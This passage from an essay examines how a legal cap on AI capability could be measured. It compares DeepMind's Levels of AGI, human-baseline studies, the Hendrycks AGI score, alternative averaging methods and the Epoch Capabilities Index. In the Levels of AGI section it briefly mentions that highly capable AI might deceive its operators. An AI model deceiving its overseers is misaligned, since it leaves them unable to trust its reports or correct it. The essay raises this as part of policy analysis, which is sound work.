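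- Some work depends on information that nobody can easily paste into a model. Toner's example was a colleague who manages grants through awkward university websites, outdated guidance and knowing whom to call.
- Other people may be trying to make the system fail. A scientist using AI rarely faces that problem, but an army does.
- Much apparently mental work still depends on being physically present, such as adjusting laboratory equipment or walking through a venue.

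Toner thought that AI could end up better than people at most or all things, but that the order in which its abilities arrive would still matter along the way.

In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025), Ethan Mollick discussed an objection from the writer Tomas Pueyo. Pueyo argued that human ability is mostly fixed while AI improves quickly, so even AI's weakest abilities may eventually pass human level. It would then hardly matter that they are weaker than its strongest ones. Mollick replied that some weaknesses may be much harder to fix than others, such as language models' inability to learn permanently from new tasks.

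Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) published the best measurements over successive models in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They first gave six older models parts of a standard human intelligence test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 99.9th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory but at the 10th for perceptual reasoning, where the other five scored below the 1st. They then wrote nine harder tests and gave them to six generations of Google's Gemini. The table shows the scores of three of those generations on six of the tests.

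| Test (% correct) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Similar puzzles in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Reversing a list of digits | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |
| Gap between best and worst of all nine tests | 66.8 | 37.8 | 20.4 |

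Galatzer-Levy and colleagues still call the growth uneven and suspect a basic limit in how these models handle images. Their newest results only partly support the suspected limit, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on the algebra puzzles in words and in pictures but remained weaker on the other two visual tests.

The gap is also shrinking partly because scores stop at 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question right on the memory tests, which used lists of up to 1,600 items, while the human versions stop at eight or nine. A later model that could handle a million items would get the same score, so any progress on pictures would make it look more even.

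*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) used a score with no upper limit and found the opposite. The study asked 30 versions of AI models to produce as many distinct, sensible ideas as they could for each of 155 scientific questions. Weak models produced few ideas on every question. The strongest produced many on some questions and very few on others, so the spread grew with ability. Some of this increase is expected, since the scores of a model that never produces more than a few ideas have little room to vary.

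The way AI's reliability falls as tasks get longer has also stayed much the same as performance has risen. Mineault and colleagues compared how long tasks take a person with how often AI completes them. GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Mythos on tasks that take about 16 hours. For an 80% success rate, the tasks had to be about one fifth as long for both models, or under a minute for GPT-4 and about three hours for Mythos.

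These results support Pueyo on the lowest scores, which have often risen quickly, and Toner and Mollick on the unevenness, which persists wherever a test is hard enough to show it. A cap that depends on the lowest score could therefore take effect suddenly. Mollick describes a project in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, which would normally take about 12 work-years. It still needed human help, partly because it couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data. If that were a system's only remaining weakness, giving it an email account would take it over the limit.

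## Percentiles of skilled adults: which people set the bar

A system at the 90th percentile outperforms 90% of the people it is compared with. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used percentiles in its well-known Levels of AGI scale. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Google DeepMind designed the scale to describe progress, not limit it. But most levels are defined by a comparison group and a cut-off, so a regulator could adopt one as a cap.

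### The Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated AI systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. The examples below are their 2023 ratings.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs |
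| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet |

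The team originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso". Narrow systems are rated in a separate column, so Stockfish can be superhuman at chess without counting as a superhuman general system. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) to classing systems as simply narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

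"Skilled adults" are the adults who have the skill being tested. For writing in English, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The same percentile is therefore a much higher bar for rare skills than for common ones. If one adult in 1,000 can read Sanskrit, the median Sanskrit reader is better at it than 99.95% of all adults. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, so the median among those who can is close to the median among all adults. A system that reached both medians would be "Competent" at both tasks.

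The phrase also doesn't settle who counts as skilled. "Skilled chess players" could mean everyone who knows the rules or only people who enter tournaments, and a program in the middle of the second group would be near the top of the first.

### What the levels leave open

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues did not say which tasks should count, what share a system must pass, or whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people are inconsistent too. They also wanted testers to keep adding new tasks.

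This works much like a rule based on the lowest score. Suppose a system must reach a level on 90 of 100 tasks to be rated at that level. A system that outperforms everyone alive on 89 tasks, but is at the 40th percentile on the other 11, would not even be rated Competent, so a law against Expert AGI would not apply to it.

The scheme's standard of proof is also better suited to describing AI systems than to regulating them. To show that a system has not reached a level, testers only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. That is a sensible check on a company that wants to claim it has built AGI, but a company trying to stay under a cap would have an incentive to present such failures as evidence that its system complies.

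The researchers knew that a single general level hides how much a system's abilities vary. They recommended that developers publish the level a system reaches on each kind of task, and warned that a system might gain strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. They expected many of the most extreme risks to appear at the top two levels, where an AI that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them. A cap meant to prevent that would probably have to stop systems at Level 3.

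### DeepMind's new reference humans

DeepMind's researchers returned to the subject twice in early 2026. In January, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed measuring each ability as a distance from the human average:

z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on AIME, an American mathematics contest, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Its z-score was 1.99, which places it in about the top 3% of contestants. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Its z-score there was −1.02, which places it in about the bottom 16%.

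These two numbers compare Gemini with different groups of people. Students have to qualify for AIME, so the first compares it with young people who are already good at mathematics, while the researchers treated the puzzle baseline as an ordinary human average. The gap between Gemini's mathematics and its visual reasoning would be much wider if both were measured against all adults. AIME scores also stop at 15, which gives a z-score of only 2.5, even if the system could have solved harder problems.

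*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with adults who have at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States), rather than with skilled adults. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a large, representative sample of these adults. For each faculty, testers would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

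A broad sample compares every faculty with the same group of people, which the 2023 scheme did not. But its top percentiles distinguish poorly between levels of specialised skill. A system at the 99th percentile of high-school graduates in problem solving could be a mediocre engineer or a superb one. Burnell and colleagues also found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google launched a public contest to build new tests.

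### One system, several verdicts

Two groups of well-educated people scored very differently on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions so that searching the web would not give away the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and had full access to the web. Guessing would give 25%. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised.

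A system scoring 50% would therefore be above one group and below the other. Most AI developers report results on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out, and Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Diamond has no ready-made human baseline. It includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so those two experts would score 100% by definition. A fair comparison needs experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

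The contestants at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad were teenagers whom their countries had picked for their mathematical ability. AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced scores of 100% for their AI systems. Seven of the 666 contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV.

Even this simple result is hard to place in the DeepMind levels. A perfect score beats 659 of the 666 contestants, or 98.9%, just short of the 99th percentile. If we count a tie as half a win, the figure becomes 99.5% and the system reaches Level 4. It can't reach Level 5 under either count, because nobody can outperform a contestant with full marks. And if the reference human is the median adult, who probably couldn't solve any of the problems, the contest gives almost no information about how far above the bar the system is.

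Comparisons between AI and skilled people vary most in forecasting. The website Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems estimate how likely future events are. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup, people were second and third, and AI held five of the top ten places. In September AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported, and no AI had won the cup before.

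Metaculus also compares bots with a panel of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported the outcomes for teams and for individuals in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Comparison in summer 2026 | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Best AI systems against everyone in the Metaculus Cup | AI |
| Best bot against the best individual professionals | Professionals, who took the top four places |
| Team of the ten best bots against team of ten professionals | Statistical tie |
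| Team of all 274 bots against team of ten professionals | Professionals, by 12.08 points per question |

The professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points and statistically significant.

If an AI ties with professional forecasters on a test, whether a cap at their level allows it depends on who has the burden of proof. The AI stays legal if a regulator must prove that it is above the cap, but not if the developer must prove that it is below. The rule would have to state who has this burden, because a small or noisy test always favours the other side.

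### What a sound human baseline needs

A human baseline depends on which people are recruited and how many. If a system outperforms 65 people in a random sample of 100, its true percentile could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 74, so the test can't show whether the system is under a limit set at the 70th percentile. Narrowing the uncertainty to two points either way would take about 2,200 people.

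High percentiles are even harder to estimate, because in a sample of 100 people the 99th percentile depends on one or two of them. Burnell and colleagues considered asking whether a system beats the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to quantify. A random sample would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including anyone from the top 1 in 10,000.

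Skilled people also need a reason to take part and try hard. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee (2026) calculated in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Paying 2,200 programmers to attempt it would cost over $17 million.

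In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing conditions matter by having 153 people and 20 AI models answer questions about pictures. In the hardest condition, people saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. People's accuracy on the same questions rose from 66.9% to 81.0%. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the hardest condition, but only six did in the easiest.

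Kang and colleagues could not reproduce some published baselines. The published human score on V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, is 98.95%, but their participants scored 60.6% in the easiest condition, even with only two answers to choose from. The researchers used only some of the original questions, and small objects may have been invisible on a screen of fixed size. They recommend letting people zoom in on such tests or labelling the score as limited by the display.

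Readers usually can't check for such differences, because even careful experiments may be reported without the necessary details. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use and how the test they took differed from the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but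 many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

Deciding which tools people may use is harder than deciding on time or screen size. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI. That is fair, but it can change what the test measures. For example, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if people can use a search engine. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues suggested that the best comparison for a self-driving car may be a person driving a car with modern safety technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

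Letting the people who set a cap use realistic tools creates a loophole if those tools include AI. Suppose the bar is a professional with the best AI assistant on the market. Each better assistant raises the professional's score, which raises the cap and allows a still better assistant. For the cap to stay constant, its definition has to fix the tools as well as the people.

### A human who doesn't exist

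Morris, Altman and colleagues point out that no single person is equally good at everything, so they use groups as their baseline. But if a regulator takes the best performer in each field, the bar combines one person's chemistry with another's law and a third's programming, and no actual person has ever performed at that level in every field.

The GPQA experts are a mild example. Their 65% score combines biologists answering biology questions, physicists answering physics and chemists answering chemistry. A system that scored 65% in every subject would match the experts' score, but few if any of the experts could reach that score in all three.

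Lowering the bar doesn't solve the problem. If a system were exactly at the median in all ten of DeepMind's faculties, half the sample would do better in any one of them. But if the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 (½ to the tenth power) would do better in all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but the system would still be unusually well-rounded.

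This matters because some harmful projects need several abilities at once. Morris, Altman and colleagues note that planning a biological attack or exploiting a computer system takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. A composite AI would have all of these, while a person who lacks one has to recruit someone else, who may refuse or call the police.

A regulator could instead require that at least one real person match the system in every domain. DeepMind's protocol would supply the data, since it scores each person in each faculty. But systems with uneven abilities would fail this test almost at once, because no one could match a system that is superhuman in even one domain.

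### Choosing a bar for a cap

A cap at the **median adult** would keep each ability within the reach of ordinary people, and testing a random sample of adults would be enough to measure the median. But it would also forbid much useful software. The median adult can't write a computer program or translate Finnish, so a system that did either passably would exceed the cap.

The **working expert** fits the argument about supervision better, because professionals already check one another's work. A hospital could assign a radiologist to review an AI that was no better than she is. But this bar allows AI to have expert ability in dangerous fields such as virology and computer intrusion, and a company could run as many copies as it can afford. People can also disagree about who counts as an expert. A system that scored 70% on GPQA would be above the experts' 65% and below their corrected 74%.

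Some people would prefer to cap AI at the level of the **best person alive**. This rule is easy to explain, since it lets AI do only what someone has shown can be done. But few people could supervise a system near that limit. If it matched the world's best mathematician, perhaps a handful of others could check its hardest proofs without help. The limit is also hard to measure, because a random sample will miss the best person, and it would change whenever someone surpassed them.

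The case for the **best team** is that organisations, not individuals, run laboratories and defend computer networks. Control may depend on whether a well-staffed institution could still catch an AI's mistakes and stop it. A team can also include the best person in each field, so at this bar the composite describes a team that could exist.

The best human team is the most permissive of the four bars and the most expensive to measure. Hiring a team of top forecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). A team also has no natural size. Ten professionals tied with ten bots but clearly outscored a team of 274, so adding members can make a team worse. Developers can also run AI systems in teams, as OpenAI did with the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Anyone setting a cap at this level would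 therefore have to specify how many copies of the AI to compare with the human team.

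## A score out of 100 against a well-educated adult

The well-educated adult falls somewhere between the median adult and the working expert. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult's cognitive versatility and proficiency. Unlike DeepMind's percentile levels, this definition comes with a list of tasks and a points system for scoring an AI from 0 to 100, where 100 means AGI.

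The 33 researchers behind it include Gabe Alfour, who co-wrote the roadmap for cognitive software, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory the list is based on. They wanted to show how much AI still lacked, not to limit AI.

### Ten domains from the study of human intelligence

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists. For over a century, researchers have given people many kinds of mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on another, and also tends to be a little better than average at rotating shapes in her head. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, uses these correlations to group the tests.

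The theory arranges these groups in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of words. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the top layer is general intelligence. Most of the main intelligence tests that psychologists give to individual patients now follow this theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues based ten domains on the broad abilities and made each worth 10 points. They left out physical abilities, such as motor skills and touch, because they wanted to measure only the mind. The table shows one of the many tests in each domain, with the points GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned.

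| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Score at least 4 out of 6 on essays from a graduate admissions test | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve over 95% of a set of competition geometry problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and complete it | 0 | 7 |
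| Working memory | Answer questions about a film up to three hours long | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after two days' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Invent answers to fewer than 5% of factual questions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
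| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and sound account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Neither model scored any points for long-term memory storage, because neither could learn something new and keep it after a conversation ended.

### Who scores 100

The pass marks are based on different groups of people. A top grade in an Advanced Placement exam puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or higher among test-takers. Full marks for the grids of shapes require a score at the 90th percentile of a human population. For the tests of fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil in one minute, a system only has to match a typical well-educated adult.

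Many well-educated adults would therefore score below 100. Someone at the 60th percentile on the grids would lose 2 points, and someone who had forgotten calculus would lose another 2. A further 3 points depend on generating pictures and short videos, which few people can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not anyone with a college degree. A law that kept AI below 100 could still allow a system that outperformed most graduates in every domain.

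*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined meaning because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. Written pass marks avoid part of this problem, since a tester can apply them without deciding what counts as human-level. But someone still had to choose each mark, and different choices would have changed the total score.

### No full score for later models

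In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the group's published scores. Nobody could therefore use the definition to settle an argument in September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither of them named a definition or a test. It compared Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the abilities involved.

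Results on single items are not enough to estimate a new total. ARC Prize recorded a near-perfect score for Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Hendrycks and colleagues link those games to an item they call adaptation, which is worth one point out of 100.

The official test for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards without knowing the rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for it. But in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 worked out six rules in an easy version and got 83% of its choices right. Passing requires fewer than 15 errors in total. At 83% accuracy, GPT-5 would make its 15th error at about the 90th card, so whether it passes could depend on the length of the test.

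Adam Khoja, one of the 33 researchers, estimated a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### How one zero changes the result

GPT-5's total of 57 is an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. With each domain on a scale from 0 to 100, the calculation is:

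(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The score for memory storage is 0, so the geometric mean is 0. The geometric mean of the other nine scores is 58. A rule based on the weakest domain also gives 0.

The last column of the next table shows what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose to 30 and nothing else changed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) tried the same change as a guess at a future GPT-6.

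| Combining rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30 for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The same improvement adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean and 54 to the geometric mean. Even a score of 1 for memory storage would raise the geometric mean from 0 to 39. Under a cap of 50 on the geometric mean, GPT-5 would look safe with a score of 0, but the full improvement in memory storage would put it over the limit.

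Hendrycks and colleagues recognised that their total score could be misleading. In their example, a system that scored 90 overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommended publishing the whole capability profile alongside the total.

### Averaging over a family of means

Fourati objects that an arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for the complete absence of an ability. He proposes to use a whole family of means, each with its own exponent p:

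mean = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

An exponent p of 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and a p of −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. For two domains with scores of 90 and 10, these three means are 50, 30 and 18. As p keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score, 10.

Since no exponent is obviously right, Fourati averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1. He uses an earlier total for GPT-5, 58 instead of 57.

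| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 here because Fourati replaced its zero with a millionth of full marks, which he describes as the smallest competence a test could detect. Using 1% of full marks instead would raise the geometric mean to 39 and the average over the range from 24 to about 36. No memory test could distinguish a millionth from zero, so much of the final score depends on an unmeasured value.

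Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24 is close to the scores of 10% and 18% that two versions of GPT-5 achieved on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. This is weak evidence, because there is no particular reason to expect a score on one set of puzzles to match an average over ten domains, and a harder or easier set would have given a different percentage.

Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmarks for four newer models, and the choice of mean reverses the order of two of them. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2 to 56.5. But if we calculate geometric means from the same scores, Claude leads 42.3 to 39.7, largely because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 on a test of finding things on a computer screen and Claude scored 36.2. A cap of 57 on the arithmetic mean would stop only GPT-5.1, while a cap of 41 on the geometric mean would stop only Claude.

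Fourati calls his measure stricter, and it is for a company claiming to have built AGI. As a cap it would be more lenient, because every serious weakness lowers a system's score and makes it easier to stay under the limit. Someone worried about strengths would choose an exponent above 1. With an exponent of 2, GPT-5 scores 65, and as the exponent grows, the result approaches 100, its highest score on any single ability.

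### Where the scale stops

GPT-5 had already earned all 10 points for mathematics in 2025. Full marks require solving competition problems for school pupils, undergraduate probability problems and some multivariable calculus. An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points as one that could do nothing harder than these tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately give a system full marks for science if it is proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology. They explain that they are testing for appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. For social science, two subjects out of five are enough.

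The speed domain shows how much this can hide. Khoja and Hiscott write that GPT-5 is much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but slower at some tasks that involve pictures, sounds or using a computer. GPT-5 scores 3 out of 10 for speed. Reading a book in seconds earns one point, the same as reading it as fast as a quick human reader.

The total can therefore show how much a system lacks, but not how far it exceeds people. GPT-5 scored 57, so under a limit of 60 it would have been in the same position as the invented System P. Getting better at mathematics could not have raised its score, but learning to recall a phone number, a short story, a film and a list of words two days later would have added 4 points and put it over the limit.

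Removing the ceiling would also require someone to decide how many points a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is worth, because most of the ten domains have no agreed unit, like a chess rating, for ability beyond an adult's. If the proof were worth 1,000 points, mathematics alone would bring the average to at least 100, whatever the scores in the other nine domains.

A low total score also doesn't guarantee that an AI is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues list several other kinds of strategically important AI, some of which they say could arrive before AGI. One could engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and another could carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. They define these by what the system can do, without reference to its score.

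### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" to mean relying on a strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is memory. A language model that cannot store long-term memories can still appear to remember last week's work if someone puts all of last week's documents into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Searching the web is another contortion, because it covers for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

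The tests are designed to rule out both workarounds. Testers must ask the memory questions in a new session and turn off web search when they check for invented facts. This shows researchers which abilities the model itself lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the workarounds are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, so the generality they appear to give is brittle.

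For a cap, however, the model needs to be tested with its workarounds. If a bank wants to know whether an AI could plan a fraud over several weeks, it doesn't matter whether the AI keeps the plan in its long-term memory or in a text file that it rereads every morning. The surrounding software made a large difference to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5's zero for memory storage may also be a poor guide to what GPT-5 could do with a good filing system. The official tests would become more misleading as the workarounds improved.

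Contortions also make domain scores harder to interpret in the other direction, because one weakness can lower several scores. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text. Trouble processing images had apparently lowered their reasoning scores. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 16 were for processing pictures and sounds or for holding them in working memory. An improvement in image processing could therefore raise several domain scores at once, and a regulator might mistake it for a broad advance.

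### Whether a theory of people fits machines

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes which abilities go together in people, but the same abilities need not go together in machines. A person who can recite the causes of the Thirty Years' War can nearly always remember what she did yesterday. GPT-5 could recite the causes but could not remember what it had done the day before.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that the theory and language models are incompatible. Its main evidence is that the same models got very different results under two marking methods. On quantitative questions, GPT-5 scored 97% when a judge assessed whether its answers were conceptually right and 28% when they had to match the expected answer exactly. This is a good reason to distrust a score whose marking method is unknown, but a weaker argument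 against the theory, because people's marks would also fall if examiners rejected correct answers for their form.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of the objection. They note that people's scores on reasoning tests predict their scores on other mental tests, but that this may not be true of AI. They therefore treat reasoning as one of ten domains, not as a guide to the other nine. Used this way, the theory is a checklist of what adults can do and doesn't have to describe how a machine works.

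This defence creates a problem for anyone setting a cap. Psychologists can infer a good deal about a person's untested abilities from a short test. If abilities correlate differently in machines, a tester can't make that inference, and a low score in one domain is no reason to expect weakness in abilities the list leaves out.

### The choice of weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain the same weight because they did not know which abilities matter most in an AI, and they describe this as one of many reasonable choices. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics raises GPT-5's score from 57 to 66. Doubling the weight of the three memory domains instead lowers it to 50. GPT-5 would therefore exceed a cap of 60 under the first set of weights but not the second.

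One advantage of a fixed list with fixed weights is that nobody can narrow these ten domains after seeing a system's results without openly revising the definition, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out in its comparison of several AGI definitions. A company therefore could not choose its system's best subjects to pass, or its worst subjects to comply with a cap. The paper still says researchers should disclose the discretionary choices in the definition. Calculating the weights statistically from many models' results would remove some of this discretion, but researchers would still have to choose which tests to include.

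### Whether people are the right yardstick

Some critics reject the human reference altogether. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is not general. They think evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

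Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, who loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess. They criticize the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as unnecessarily narrow, and as inconsistent because, under it, abilities that are only human count as general.

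Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have answered that the brain is general in the sense that a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They propose a different goal for AI research, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. It means an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things people cannot. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks, and expect specialised systems to do better than general ones.

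This may be right as advice about what to build, but it is a much weaker objection to a human-level cap, because the case for a cap does not depend on human intelligence being general. People would have to supervise the AI, so what they can follow is relevant even if it is a poor measure of intelligence. Similarly, airlines limit the weight of suitcases partly because baggage handlers have to lift them, and that limit is reasonable even if human strength is an arbitrary point on the scale of possible forces.

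One problem the argument raises for a cap is that AI systems could have abilities people lack. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals use to find their way by sound. Such an ability has no human baseline, so a list of human domains will leave it out, and a system could become very powerful at something the score doesn't count.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gives most of its points for what a system can do at the time of the test. It gives 10 points for lasting learning and one for adaptation. A system that learned quickly could be under the limit when the regulator tested it, pick up a new skill during ordinary work, and be over the limit a week later, even though its developer had changed nothing.

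## One scale from many benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The score out of 100 has a fixed maximum, and its designers chose the weights by hand. Epoch AI avoids both problems with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, has no maximum, and derives its weights from those results. The index estimates latent ability, which researchers can't observe directly but infer from the pattern of results on many tests. The index is probably the strongest technical case for describing general AI ability with a single number.

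The index began as a response to how quickly benchmarks stop being useful for comparing models. Two weak models can both score 0% on a benchmark even if one is far better than the other, and two strong models can both score 100%. A benchmark only distinguishes models that score between these extremes, and AI improves so quickly that new models soon score near the top.

### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each AI model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

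expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in Elo's chess formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with ability. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and hard ones.

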